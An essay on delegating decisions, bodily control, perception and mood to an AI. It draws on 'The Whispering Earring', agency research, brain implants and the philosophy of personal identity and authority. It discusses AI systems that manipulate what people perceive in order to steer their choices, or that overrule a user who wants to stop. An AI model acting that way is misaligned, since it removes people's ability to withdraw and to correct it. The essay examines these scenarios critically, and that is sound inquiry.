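# Handing Senses, Emotions and Bodily Control to an AI: Autonomy, Safety and Whether a Person Could Withdraw

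## The scenario, stage by stage

Delegating to a machine means letting it make or carry out a decision that you could have made yourself. A driver who follows a navigation app delegates the choice of route, and a pilot who switches on the autopilot delegates the flying. Philosophers and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have asked what would happen if someone with a direct link to a very capable AI kept delegating without limit. The person would let the AI choose their career and later their breakfast, then move their arms and legs, then adjust what they see and how they feel. No existing device does all of this, but separate devices do small parts of it, mostly in people with paralysis or brain diseases.

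Could the person take back what they had handed over? If the AI chooses better than the person, is there anything to worry about? Much of the discussion of AI safety concerns systems that pursue the wrong goals or make bad mistakes. The scenario assumes an AI with neither fault, and many people still find the outcome alarming. Others want a close link between brain and machine, some because they think it would protect people from AI.

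### From advice to a point of no return

The scenario begins with advice on large decisions, such as whether to take a job or leave a marriage. The person hears the advice, thinks about it, and decides whether to follow it. This resembles having a wise friend, except that the AI has a better record.

The advice then spreads to everything, including bedtime, lunch and the wording of a text message. This probably changes how the person decides. They could examine a recommendation that came twice a year, but when they get four hundred a day, all of them good, they have little reason to examine any of them and no time to do it.

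In the next stage, the AI moves the body directly. Until then, a person can refuse the AI's advice by not acting on it. Once the machine's signals contract the muscles, the person can no longer refuse by doing nothing.

In the next stage, the user also gives the AI control of their perception and mood. Before this, a user with doubts could still look at how their life was going and ask whether they liked it. If the AI also determines what they see and how contented they feel, that check is much less reliable, because the AI produces both the outcome and the evidence they would use to judge it.

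The scenario ends at a point after which the person cannot stop. Nothing has to happen on the day they pass it, and they could pass it before the other stages are complete. For example, a person could lose the ability to manage alone while the AI still only talks to them. Stages can also be skipped, since a brain implant could alter someone's mood without ever having given them advice. The usual order, from arrangements that look easy to leave to ones that look hard to leave, is convenient for explaining the scenario, but real devices do not follow it.

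### "The Whispering Earring"

The very short story "The Whispering Earring" contains most of this scenario. *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism* (2012), a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, includes the full text. The earring is a small piece of topaz on a gold wire. It whispers to anyone who puts it on, "Better for you if you take me off." If the wearer ignores this, the earring never repeats it.

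From then on the earring advises the wearer on decisions, and it is always right. By this Alexander means that its advice is always better than what the wearer would have come up with alone. It is not necessarily the best advice possible, and it won't necessarily make the wearer a king. The earring aims at the wearer's happiness and has no separate purpose of its own. If a wearer would be happiest doing mediocre work and then going home to bed, it recommends that. A book in the story records the lives of 274 wearers. None of them regretted following the advice, and everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so.

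The advice starts with major life decisions and spreads to sleep and breakfast. As the earring gets used to the wearer, it switches to a language of rapid hisses and clicks, each corresponding to a movement of a single muscle, such as tightening the biceps by about a third or forming the letter "p". The wearer finds this strange at first, but with repetition the link between sound and muscle becomes as automatic as jumping at a sudden shout. The earring doesn't change after this, and the wearer usually ends up rich and much loved, with a large and happy family.

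An investigator named Kadmi Rachumion then confirms that the first advice was the same in every case. He also questions the priests who prepare the dead for burial, and they eventually admit that the wearers' brains were deformed. The neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles most reasoning and planning, had wasted away, while the lower regions that control reflexes had grown far larger than normal. He puts the earring on himself, questions it for two hours in three languages, takes it off, and recommends that the city lock it in the deepest part of its vaults.

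Readers usually take this as a warning against handing one's agency to a helpful machine, although ussri disputes that reading in *Contra The Usual Interpretation Of "The Whispering Earring"*.

One gap in the story as a model of the scenario is that the earring doesn't control perception. A commenter on Scott's post, ari_rahikkala, filled this gap by imagining "Consequence Glasses". They make a trustworthy business partner look well dressed and salad taste wonderful, and they present a plan that would damage the wearer's career in an annoying voice. A knob sets their strength from 0 to 1, and only the wearer turns it. The glasses give no orders, so the wearer feels in charge throughout and finds good choices easy. The commenter thought the damage to wearers' brains made the earring too easy to refuse, and that something like the glasses would be much harder to object to. That seems right,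 and it is a reason not to rely on the brain damage when using the story as an argument.

The story also doesn't establish whether a long-term wearer could stop. Nobody in it tries and fails. Kadmi, a sceptic who asks questions and follows no advice, can remove the earring after two hours, but that is little evidence about someone who has worn it for twenty years. Kadmi also hears testimony from "all living wearers" at a time when a priest has the only earring. Presumably, then, some people had worn it and were living without it, but Alexander doesn't say how they were doing.

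### Autonomy, control and the sense of agency

The wearer's autonomy, control and sense of agency are three different things. Autonomy means running one's life by one's own judgement and values. Control is the power to determine what one's body does or which decision takes effect, whether or not one feels in control. The sense of agency is the feeling "I did this". The review *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* defines it as the experience of initiating and controlling an action, and notes that it can extend to the purpose behind a movement, as when someone presses a button to book a flight.

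The three usually go together, but brain stimulation can separate them. In *Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness*, researchers applied current to the brains of patients who were making a hand movement and reporting, as they went, whether it was going correctly. Stimulating the premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements, stopped the hand completely, but patients still said "OK" in eight of nine trials. When the researchers stopped the hand by stimulating a neighbouring region that processes touch and body position, patients noticed every time and said "STOP". This shows that a person can sincerely report doing something that their body is not doing. Only four patients received premotor stimulation in this version of the task, though four more gave the same result when they reported after a delay. The task also measured whether people noticed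 that their hand had stopped, which is close to the sense of agency but not identical to it.

The reverse also occurs, when a person has control but does not feel that they do. Some people with psychosis have delusions of control, in which they move their own limbs but feel that an outside force is moving them. *Exploring the relationship between dissociative experiences and recovery in psychosis* describes an atypical perception of agency as the core of such delusions.

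Even the urge to act can come from outside. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* describes experiments on the supplementary motor area, another region involved in preparing movement. A weak current there gave people an urge to move a particular part of the body, and a stronger current at the same spot made the muscles contract. Someone who acted on such an urge could reasonably believe that the movement was their own idea.

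Autonomy and control also differ in more ordinary cases. A person who hires a fund manager gives up control of each trade but may still live by their own values. A person who lives in fear of a violent partner controls every muscle but has very little say over their own life. A machine that moves the body can even increase autonomy. The clinical review *Brain-computer interface* describes a man with severe weakness in all four limbs after a spinal injury. Surgeons placed electrodes in his brain to read his intended movements and 36 more in his right arm to stimulate the muscles. With a motorised support to hold the arm up, he could reach, grasp and feed himself when he chose.

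The earring's wearers are harder to classify. They have little control by the end, since the clicks drive their muscles. It is unclear whether they still feel that they are acting. Alexander compares their movements to a startle, and people who jump at a shout don't usually feel that they decided to jump. As for autonomy, the wearers keep their own goals, but the earring decides how to reach them. Most existing research addresses only part of this. *Reconceptualizing the sense of agency* points out that experiments have concentrated on visible movements and their effects, such as pressing a key and hearing a tone. They have revealed less about whether a person feels like the author of a decision, which is what matters while the AI is still only giving advice.

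### What withdrawal requires

Withdrawal means taking decisions, perception and movement back from the system and living without it. A person must want to stop, be able to stop the system, and be able to manage afterwards. Lacking any one of these prevents withdrawal.

In the earring story, withdrawal fails because wearers don't want to stop. Nothing prevents them from lifting the wire off the ear, but they have no regrets, so they leave it on. Their lack of regret could mean that the arrangement is good or that they have lost the capacity to judge it, and we can't tell which from the 274 histories. If a system also set the wearer's mood, it would be even harder to tell. The stimulation experiments give this worry some support, but not much, because a brief urge to move a hand is very different from a settled wish to keep a device.

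Whether a person can stop the system depends on where the switch is and what they need to use it. An earring comes off by hand, but if the system moves the hand, the person needs another way to stop it, such as a timer or someone else with the authority to switch it off. One of Alexander's commenters, gjm11, proposed deciding in advance to wear the earring a day or two each week, and to take it off for a month if it ever recommends something without a plausible rationale. This rule might work for career advice, but it would not work for muscle commands, because nobody can say whether there is a plausible rationale for tightening one's biceps by a third.

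How well a person manages afterwards depends on what they can still do and what other help they have. The wearers whose neocortices had wasted away would presumably do very badly. Real users of implants face a milder form of the problem. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026) argue in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* that losing a function a person relies on becomes a safety concern when the loss risks real harm or leaves no effective fallback, even if the implant has not injured the body.

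### What brain implants can do in late 2026

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads brain activity, stimulates the brain, or does both. Reading carries signals from the person to the machine, which extends what the person can do. An AI that moved someone's body or changed their mood through an implant would need to send signals from the machine to the person.

Most of the recent progress is in reading brain signals. Neuralink, co-founded by Elon Musk, makes an implant that translates intended movements into computer commands. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that in November 2026 the company announced permission from the US regulator for a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that can support an application to sell a device. More than 30 people had taken part in its work by then. The implant remains experimental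 and restores neither movement nor sensation. China has gone further commercially. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) reports that the national regulator approved an implant called NEO, which helps people with paralysis use a hand, after a trial with 32 cases. In July, China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) reported that a patient in Shanghai had become the first to receive a commercially approved brain-computer interface (BCI) implant.

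Stimulation is less advanced. Xing and colleagues describe five people who felt touch when researchers stimulated their brains, over periods of 2 to 10 years. They received a total of 623 hours of stimulation across 27 implant-years, or less than four minutes a day on average, in monitored sessions with preset limits. Xing and colleagues warn that this does not establish a safe level for continuous everyday use. Artificial hearing has a longer history, mostly through cochlear implants, which stimulate the auditory nerve. In October 2026 China approved its first implant that produces hearing by stimulating the brainstem, for children whom a cochlear implant cannot help, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc phê duyệt sản phẩm giao diện thần kinh thính giác*. Neuralink's planned vision implant was still waiting for permission for human tests in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial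 participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6*. Newer hardware can in principle both record and stimulate at scale. SciTechDaily describes a chip called BISC that can record from 1,024 channels simultaneously and has 16,384 channels for stimulation, but its use in people had so far consisted of short recordings during surgery.

The number of people with implants depends on what is counted. Xing and colleagues cite one review that found 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and another that found 214 patients under broader criteria. In *What makes brain implants more than just a sci-fi fantasy*, Swetlitz, Rai and Tong put the number of recipients "only in the hundreds" in May 2026. Fewer people are probably living with one, since the largest company figure they give, more than 85 patients, is for a Precision Neuroscience device whose US clearance covers less than 30 days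 of use.

These totals leave out deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which electrodes deep in the brain deliver pulses to treat Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric conditions. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of patients worldwide at more than 244,000. DBS fits the broad definition of a BCI because it stimulates the brain, but specialists generally treat it as a separate and simpler technology. It may be the more informative of the two for this scenario, because far more people have lived with it and it acts on the brain directly.

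### Which parts of the scenario exist

AI systems already give advice on decisions large and small without an implant, but their advice lacks the earring's perfect record. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) describes the closest thing to a direct link, a prototype in which one Neuralink participant uses the implant to instruct Grok, an AI agent that then performs tasks on a computer. Neuralink has published no figures on the prototype's speed, accuracy or reliability. The instructions run from the person to the AI, the opposite direction from the earring's.

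A smaller feature of the same prototype is more relevant to stopping. Participants used to press a physical button to start and end the decoding of their speech. The new software detects from brain activity when the person wants to speak. This helps people whose disease is taking away the use of their hands, but it also means the software now controls when decoding starts and ends.

Machines can move human limbs, as the case of the man who fed himself shows. Researchers have also connected AI models to electrodes on the skin that contract the muscles of healthy people. These systems produce particular movements, and none of them controls a person's body all day to follow a plan.

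For perception, existing technology can produce sensations of touch and restore hearing, which adds a signal the person was missing. No existing technology resembles the Consequence Glasses, which would alter how everything looks and tastes according to where each choice leads. Mood does have a real counterpart, because DBS can change how people feel, and sometimes that is the purpose of the treatment.

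The scenario's point of no return has only partial real-world counterparts. People come to depend on implants, and losing one can leave them worse off than they would have been with a good fallback. No research shows that good advice from a machine causes the human neocortex to waste away. It is harder to say whether a device that changes how people feel can also change whether they want to keep it, and the nearest evidence comes from patients with DBS.

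## The view that the person survives as part of the combined system

In a 2026 essay, ussri argues that one can accept every detail of the earring story, including that the wearers' brains wasted away, and still deny that they lost anything important. The essay replies to another blogger, Dentosal, who had used the earring as a parable about handing one's planning and self-control to the AI assistant Claude. ussri accepts that the parable may fit today's assistants, because nobody can guarantee that they are honest or that they preserve their users' values, but the essay is about a device that really had the earring's properties. ussri thinks a person who wore such a device might survive as part of a combined system, with some of their mind in their head and some in the earring.

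### What the wearers keep

Suppose a process preserves your behaviour, goals, relationships and whatever you need to remember, and on reflection you approve of the person you have become. The only thing lost is your original brain tissue doing its original job. Readers who call this death must think that the tissue matters for its own sake, and ussri asks them to explain why. If a computer gives the same answer as an abacus for every possible input, ussri sees no sense in denying that it is a real abacus. A machine that reproduced a person's memories, values and behaviour would have to contain a very detailed model of that person, and ussri would be willing to go on living as such a model.

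ussri uses the wasted brains to argue that the wearer survives, though most readers take them as proof that something terrible happened. Wearers who have hardly any neocortex left still run their affairs, and their families still love them. The information that makes this possible must be somewhere. Either Alexander wasn't trying to get the anatomy right, in which case the brains aren't good evidence of anything, or the earring now holds what the neocortex used to hold and the wearer has moved into it.

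However, the earring could work with much less than the wearer's whole mind. To keep a family happy, it needs information about what the children like and how the wearer usually talks, but not the wearer's private memory of being lonely at school, unless that memory would affect what the wearer does. ussri also points out that nobody in the story changes character. This is very weak evidence that the person survives, because Alexander doesn't describe any wearer's character before or after they put on the earring.

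ussri's most persuasive comparison is with stimulants, which ussri takes for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). People don't usually accuse someone with ADHD of handing their will over to a chemical. The drug makes it easier to start tasks that the person already wanted to do, and ussri endorses its effects even when off it. A wheelchair is similar. It makes a partly paralysed person more mobile, and few people would call it harmful because the person's legs get weaker from lack of use. If we accept this in the legs, why not in the brain?

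The comparisons with stimulants and wheelchairs fit the early years with the earring, when it suggests a career and the wearer could take it off for a week, much better than they fit the late ones. Someone who takes stimulants can skip a dose, look at their life without the drug, and decide which version they prefer, which is why ussri's approval carries some weight. A wearer whose neocortex has gone cannot do the same and, unlike a wheelchair user, no longer decides where to go.

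The earring first advises the wearer to take it off, which is hard to explain if the earring is harmless. ussri reads this advice as something like informed consent, because the earring knows that many people would regard the process as the end of them and warns them before starting. ussri suspects that a wearer who shared ussri's views might not hear the warning. In the story, however, the first advice was the same in every case that Kadmi checked, so either none of those wearers held such views or the warning was about something else. pktechgirl, commenting on Scott's original post, suggested a more mundane explanation, that the earring's advice isn't the best possible, so someone whose judgement would have kept improving without it might do better to take it off.

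### Parfit on survival and Clark and Chalmers on the mind's limits

ussri's argument relies on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we worry about the wrong thing when we ask whether we will survive. Parfit thought that what should concern us is whether a future person will have the right psychological links to us. These include remembering an experience, carrying out an intention and keeping a trait of character. Parfit called two people at different times "connected" if such links run directly between them, and "continuous" if an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being six, but she is continuous with the child because each year of her life was strongly connected to the next. For Parfit, it didn't matter much whether a brain or a machine produced the links.

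The wearer of a slow-acting earring largely meets this standard, since they share nearly everything with the wearer of the day before. But Parfit thought that direct connections mattered too, and these can fade. After forty years of small improvements, the wearer might have very little in common with the person who first put the earring on, even if the chain between them was unbroken. Ordinary life can also change people this much, so the point isn't decisive, although in ordinary life no single outside system chooses every step.

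Parfit's theory does not explain how an earring could be part of a person. In *The Extended Mind*, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, while Inga, who wants to visit the same museum, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address, and that Otto believed it before he looked. They conclude that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it plays the same role for him that memory plays for Inga.

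An outside process can count as thinking even when it works better than the brain. Clark and Chalmers give the example of the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling blocks into gaps. Turning a block on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while imagining the turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn blocks on the screen to find out whether they fit, and Clark and Chalmers regard this as part of the player's thinking.

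Clark and Chalmers give four features that make Otto a clear case. He nearly always consults the notebook when it is relevant, can easily get the information in it, accepts that information automatically, and has consciously accepted it in the past. The earring has the first three features. It lacks the fourth because, unlike the notebook, which contains what Otto wrote down, it keeps producing judgements that the wearer has never made. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether a belief needs the fourth feature, so lacking it doesn't rule the earring out.

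A more serious limitation is that Clark and Chalmers's argument is about beliefs, and they allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head. Otto also does a great deal himself. He hears about the exhibition, wants to see it and sets off. Their argument therefore gives good support to the idea that an earring could become part of a living person's mind, but little to the idea that the person would still be there once the earring did everything.

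### Egan's jewel

ussri also compares the earring to a device invented by the science-fiction writer Greg Egan. Egan (1995), in *Learning to Be Me*, describes a world in which nearly everyone has a small computer, the jewel, in their skull from early childhood. It receives everything the senses receive. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties. Surgeons connect the jewel to the body and turn the teacher off, and for a week a computer checks that the jewel and the brain are still sending the same signals. Then the surgeons throw the brain away. The jewel doesn't age, so the patient can expect to live more or less forever.

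The narrator tries to reassure his frightened wife, Daphne. He asks whether she would still be herself if a stroke destroyed a small part of her brain and doctors replaced it with a machine. Of course, she says. He then asks whether the same would be true if they did this a thousand times. She replies that this doesn't necessarily follow, and she is right. A man can go bald one hair at a time, even though losing a single hair doesn't make him bald. But Daphne can't say which replacement would end her life, and Parfit would say that there is no such point.

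Daphne switches, and the narrator loses his nerve and runs away. Years later he books the operation himself. Two months before it, his body stops obeying him. He works out that the teacher has broken down and that he is the jewel. He had never controlled the body. His lifelong sense of agency came from the teacher, which kept correcting him so that his wishes matched the body's movements. After the operation, the jewel controls the body, and the original brain spends its last week alive and helpless.

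ussri calls this a particular failure, and says that the switch works in most cases. The narrator suspects otherwise. The jewel deliberately leaves out the death of brain cells, so without the teacher it must eventually drift away from the brain, and the narrator thinks that the hospitals check for only a week because they know this. Surgeons switch a quarter of a million people a day. If even one jewel in 100,000 diverged during that week, there would be about 900 such cases a year. The narrator guesses that hospitals erase the records and destroy the brain, which is the only witness.

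He is guessing, and he has reason to be paranoid, so this doesn't refute ussri. But the evidence that the other switches succeeded is also weak. Daphne writes afterwards that she is exactly the person she always was, but the jewel had spent decades learning to write the letters she would write, so this letter would presumably have been the same whether or not she had survived. The contentment of the earring's 274 wearers is weak evidence for the same reason.

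The narrator of another Egan story, *Closer* (1992), had no such doubts when he switched at eighteen, because he had always thought of himself as the jewel and of his brain as a device for getting it started. The law in that story identifies people by their jewel's serial number. Attitudes like his would make switching much less frightening, but they can't determine who survives it, since two people could have the same operation and hold opposite views about it.

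### Copying a person and improving on one

Even if the jewel does preserve people, the earring might not. The teacher corrects the jewel until it thinks what the brain thinks. Nobody corrects the earring in this way, and its advice is supposed to differ from what the wearer would have come up with. If grandmaster Magnus Carlsen played every move that a chess engine suggested, he would win more games but do less of the thinking himself. The engine would share his goal of winning, but it wouldn't be a copy of him.

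On this view, people can get better at things without ceasing to exist. A woman who stops putting off difficult conversations makes better decisions than before, and she is still the same woman. ussri describes the earring's wearers as more competent and less "akratic", meaning less inclined to act against their own better judgement. If the earring does what the wearer would have done with more time, knowledge and willpower, its choices still depend on the wearer in the way that matters.

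But Alexander's earring aims only at the wearer's happiness, and many people want other things as well. Suppose a man would choose, after long reflection, to spend ten years caring for a difficult father, knowing he would be happier abroad. An improved version of him would stay home and care for his father more patiently. A device that maximised his happiness would send him abroad, and he might well not regret it, but his lack of regret wouldn't show that the choice was his. The survival view is much more plausible for a device that improves how people pursue their own aims than for one that replaces those aims with happiness, as the earring in the story seems to do.

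Alexander pressed a similar point when a commenter, celandine13, asked who cares which being lives the successful life, so long as somebody does. He asked whether she would swallow a parasitic worm that ate her brain, absorbed her goals and lived much the same life, only better. Most people would refuse. The example shows that sharing someone's goals isn't enough to be them, although ussri could answer that a worm with all her memories and personality would be a different matter. People would still find that worm revolting, so it is hard to know how much to trust their refusal.

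### Whether a model of a person is a living person

Knowing all about someone is also different from being them. Clark and Chalmers suggest that the waiter at a favourite restaurant might store some of your beliefs about which meals you like. Suppose he could predict everything you would order, say and do. If you died, he could imitate you very well, but you would not be alive. ussri would probably answer that the waiter predicts your thoughts without going through them, and that a good enough model would have to go through them. That may be true of a model that is accurate in every possible situation, but we don't know that it is true of one that only needs to produce a successful life.

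The philosopher Susan Schneider warns in *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019) that if microchips can't support consciousness, replacing the parts of the brain responsible for it would leave something that behaved like the person but experienced nothing. One of ussri's readers thought this could happen gradually to the earring's wearers, until nobody was there. A commenter on the original story suggested something similar, and Alexander replied that he couldn't be certain it was wrong but wouldn't expect it.

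Schneider also warns that the replacement might be conscious and still be somebody else. She considers the view that a person is a pattern of mental organisation, which any suitable material can carry. In Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, a dying man called Jake Sullivan pays a company to copy his mind into an android. The scan works, but he is still dying, and the android goes off to live his life. Both have the same pattern, but they can't both be the original Jake. Schneider considers adding the condition that a person must follow an unbroken path through space and time. The android doesn't meet this condition, so the upload hasn't saved Jake.

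This objection is weaker against the earring than against the android, because the wearer has one body throughout, the changes happen slowly, and no separate copy is made. But if someone copied the contents of a mature earring into a second one and put it on a stranger, Jake's problem would return. Parfit would accept this, because he thought that a relationship as good as survival could hold between one person and two successors. Someone who finds that unbelievable should probably reject ussri's argument too, because it depends on Parfit on this point.

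The wearer would have difficulty checking whether they had survived. One of ussri's readers argued that any real device could only approximate a person, and that verifying how close it came might take an impossible amount of computing power. The mathematics is doubtful because it treats a person as a set of infinitely precise numbers. Another reader replied that you could change one of the numbers slightly and still have the same person. Even without this argument, friends can only observe behaviour, which the device is good at producing, and by the time the wearer could examine the result from the inside, the device would be carrying out much of that examination.

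### Who would take back control

Some people who agree that a machine could run a person's mind still think the earring's wearers disappear. Vladimir Nesov, in *Superintelligence Can't Solve the Problem of Deciding What You'll Do* (2024), says that a superintelligence might simulate you better than your own body does. He compares this to a compiler, which turns a programmer's code into faster instructions that still do what the programmer wrote. The resulting decisions would be yours. But the superintelligence can't make your decisions in your place, because a decision made by something else isn't yours, however good it is. If it showed you a proof that you were about to accept a job, you could turn the job down and make the proof wrong. The proof would control you only if you were someone who did whatever such proofs predicted.

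Commenters objected that a superintelligence wouldn't need to show anyone a proof. It could arrange what people see and hear until they chose what it wanted, just as someone can boil water on a stove without steering each molecule. Nesov answers that a person manipulated that heavily is no longer present, even though the body carries on, because the decisions no longer come from them.

One commenter then asked whether the missing person could reappear if the superintelligence vanished. The commenter compared the missing person to someone who repeats everything a cult leader says, and who can come back by changing the one decision to obey. This seems right for the cult member, who still has a working brain, and for an earring wearer in the first few years. It doesn't work for a wearer whose neocortex has wasted away. Nesov's phrase "no longer present" could describe someone in either condition,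 but only someone whose brain still works has any prospect of withdrawing.

If ussri is right, a priest who removed the earring from an old wearer wouldn't be rescuing anyone and might be committing something close to murder. Clark and Chalmers note that removing the outside part of a combined system reduces what it can do, just as removing part of the brain would. They suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with their person.

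In *Where Am I?*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagines that surgeons keep his brain in a vat in Houston, and that it controls his body by radio while the body is in a tunnel under Tulsa. While the links work, he concludes that he is in both places. When they fail, he finds himself in Houston without a body, because that is where the thinking happens. If an old wearer's thinking happens in the earring, then taking it off would leave the person in the earring and the body almost empty.

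The survival view implies that a long-term wearer never lost control, since the earring making the decisions is now part of them. It therefore doesn't explain how anyone could regain control. A combined system might still decide to separate, and an earring that held all of a person's memories could perhaps retrain their brain, much as Egan's teacher trained the jewel. Nothing in Alexander's story suggests this is possible.

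The view is least helpful for the years in between, when the brain still does much of the thinking and might disagree with the earring. If both are parts of the person, the view doesn't settle whose decision should take effect. Egan's hospitals favour the brain until the operation and the jewel after it, but that rule doesn't follow from any theory of identity. A wearer who wanted to stop but was overruled by the earring would get no comfort from hearing that the earring was also part of them.

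It therefore matters how early someone makes up their mind about ussri's argument. For a new wearer who isn't sure, a month without the earring means only a month of worse decisions, and it keeps withdrawal possible if the argument is wrong. For a long-term wearer, a month without it could be fatal on either theory, and they would have to rely on the earring to judge whether to take the risk.

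## The view that obeying a better judge is reasonable

Someone who rejects ussri's argument about survival can still think that the earring's wearers behave sensibly. They want their lives to go well, and the earring's advice serves that aim better than their own judgment, so they follow it, much as a patient follows a good doctor's advice. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when this is reasonable in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He wrote mainly about governments and law, but his account applies to anyone who tells someone else what to do, and philosophers have recently begun to apply it to AI.

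### Raz's account of authority

Raz thought that authorities earn their position by serving the people under them. According to his normal justification thesis, the usual way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second would probably act better on the reasons they already have by accepting the first's instructions as binding than by working things out alone. Suppose a woman with a heart condition wants to live a long time and keep playing tennis before she ever meets a cardiologist. If following his prescriptions serves those aims better than choosing her own drugs would, he passes the test. Raz also thought an authority should base its instructions on the reasons of the people who receive them, so a cardiologist who prescribed whatever a drug company paid him to would be abusing his position.

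According to the pre-emption thesis, an authority's instruction replaces some of a person's own reasons rather than simply being added to them. If the woman weighs the prescription against her hunch that tablets are bad for her, she will sometimes follow the hunch and lose the benefit of having a cardiologist. She can still think about the hunch, provided she doesn't act on it. The thesis excludes only reasons for disobeying. *The Service Conception* notes that Raz allowed people to act on reasons that support the instruction, so she may take the tablets because she wants to play tennis.

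The independence condition limits this view. As Raz states it in his later article *The Problem of Authority*, authority covers only matters on which acting rightly is more important than deciding for oneself. Hardly anyone minds having their heart drug chosen for them, but many people would want to choose their own husband or wife even if a matchmaker had a better record. People who accept the condition can still disagree about whether it exempts the choice of a career from authority.

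### When overruling a better judge helps

Suppose a person and an AI system each answer 100 yes-or-no questions. The person is right 70 percent of the time and the system 90 percent, and their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to slip on the questions the person gets wrong. On average, the answers fall out like this:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
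| Person right | 63 | 7 |
| Person wrong | 27 | 3 |

The person and the system disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of those. A person who always follows the system gets 90 cases right. A person who overrules it at every disagreement gets 70 right, the same as they would have got alone: the 63 that both get right, plus the 7 disagreements in which the person is right. Tossing a coin at each disagreement gives 80 on average.

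An AI trained on human writing might share its user's blind spots, so their errors may not be independent. But however much their errors overlap, if the AI is right 90 times and the person 70 times on the same questions, the AI is right in 20 more of their disagreements than the person is.

Raz considered a compromise in which people give the authority's reasons some extra weight, say 20 percent, and then decide for themselves. He rejected it because they would make as many mistakes as before in the cases where they still went against the authority. In *Against Deference to Authority*, Quigley (2023) replies that this assumes people have no information that distinguishes one disagreement from another, but they often have some. If 3 of the 7 mistakes that only the system makes are obvious, such as recommending a drug that the person is allergic to, a person who overrules only those 3 gets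 93 right.

Vague doubts are much less useful. Suppose the person feels uneasy in 5 of the 7 disagreements where the system is wrong, and in 5 of the 27 where it is right. Overruling the system whenever they feel uneasy would correct five errors and introduce five new ones. Because the system is right in 27 of the 34 disagreements, a warning sign is worth acting on only if it is at least nearly four times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right.

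Raz allowed for some of this by distinguishing clear mistakes from large ones. A person can spot a clear mistake without redoing the authority's reasoning, but sometimes only an expert can spot a large one. Quigley points out that many mistakes fall in between, where something looks suspicious and a sensible person would want to think further. Quigley suggests disobeying only above some level of confidence, perhaps 75 percent. That confidence has to take the system's answer into account. Someone who is 75 percent sure on their own evidence, and then learns that a system with independent errors that is right 90 percent of the time disagrees, should drop to 25 percent.

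Quigley would replace Raz's strict deference with a habit of obeying automatically until something odd makes the person stop and think. This probably better describes someone who gets four hundred good recommendations a day, but the habit only works while they can still notice that something is odd.

### Whether the better judge has a right to be obeyed

The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that someone doesn't gain a right to rule you because you would be better off obeying them. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, quotes his example of a man saving for retirement who would do best to follow a financial expert's directives. The man would be a fool to buy lottery tickets instead, but he wouldn't be disobeying anyone entitled to command him. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall says that the benefits of obeying are the wrong kind of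 reason to support such a right. Similarly, an offer of $1,000 to believe that the earth is flat gives you a reason to want the belief, but no evidence for it.

As McBride reconstructs his reply, Raz accepts that the adviser has no authority over what the man does, but holds that she has authority over what he should believe. Once she has named a pension fund and he believes her, he knows as well as she does which fund to buy, so she no longer passes the test. Raz treats coordination rules differently, because until a government picks a side of the road to drive on, there is no correct side for an expert to know about.

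This reply makes it harder to use Raz to defend the earring. An AI that recommends a job is in the same position as the financial adviser. Its user may have excellent reasons to believe the recommendation and act on it, but has no duty to obey the AI. They can stop listening without wronging it, and its better record gives it no right to continue when they ask it to stop. Raz's account doesn't address whether an AI would comply with such a request.

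Darwall's objection is weaker against the modest claim that obeying is sensible, since the man saving for retirement should still buy the fund. It becomes more serious if a company decides what the AI aims at. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that it matters who exercises power, not only whether they exercise it well and for good purposes. Even if the users were content, that wouldn't show that the company was entitled to run their lives.

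### One subject at a time

For Raz, authority extends only to particular people on particular matters. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which applies his account to generative AI and lawmaking, likewise describes authority as a relation to certain subjects within a certain scope. Raz's example is a pharmacologist, who should defer to the law about many things but not about which drugs are safe to take.

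The pharmacologist's expertise may help her less than she thinks. Suppose 20 of her 100 decisions are about drugs and she gets 19 of them right, while the system is right 90 percent of the time on every kind of decision. If she decides the drug questions and defers on the rest, she gets 91 right, compared with 90 if she defers on everything. That advantage disappears once the system reaches 95 percent on drugs. On Raz's account, she should then defer on drugs too.

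It still wouldn't give her a reason to let the system run her friendships. A biopsy can often settle whether a diagnosis was right, but nobody can find out whether she would have been happier with a different best friend, so the system's good record in medicine is poor evidence of how well it would choose her friends. The independence condition also matters here, because most people would feel differently about a friend visiting them in hospital if they learned that an AI had chosen the friend, the day and the flowers.

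Quigley doubts that anyone can draw the boundaries in advance, because people with no expertise sometimes know something important about their own case. In one of Quigley's examples, a government reasonably bans travel between districts during a pandemic, and someone's sick relative lives a few streets away in another district. The officials know far more about epidemics, but that is little reason to leave the relative without help. This is a good objection to deferring to laws, which have to be simple enough to apply to everyone. It is weaker against an AI linked to one person's brain, which could tailor every instruction to that person and would probably know about the relative.

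### Checking the record

So far the person has known that the system is right 90 percent of the time. McBride reads Raz's reply to Darwall as requiring that a person under an authority be able to know that the authority knows better. Without this requirement, people would have reason to obey advisers they couldn't tell apart from frauds.

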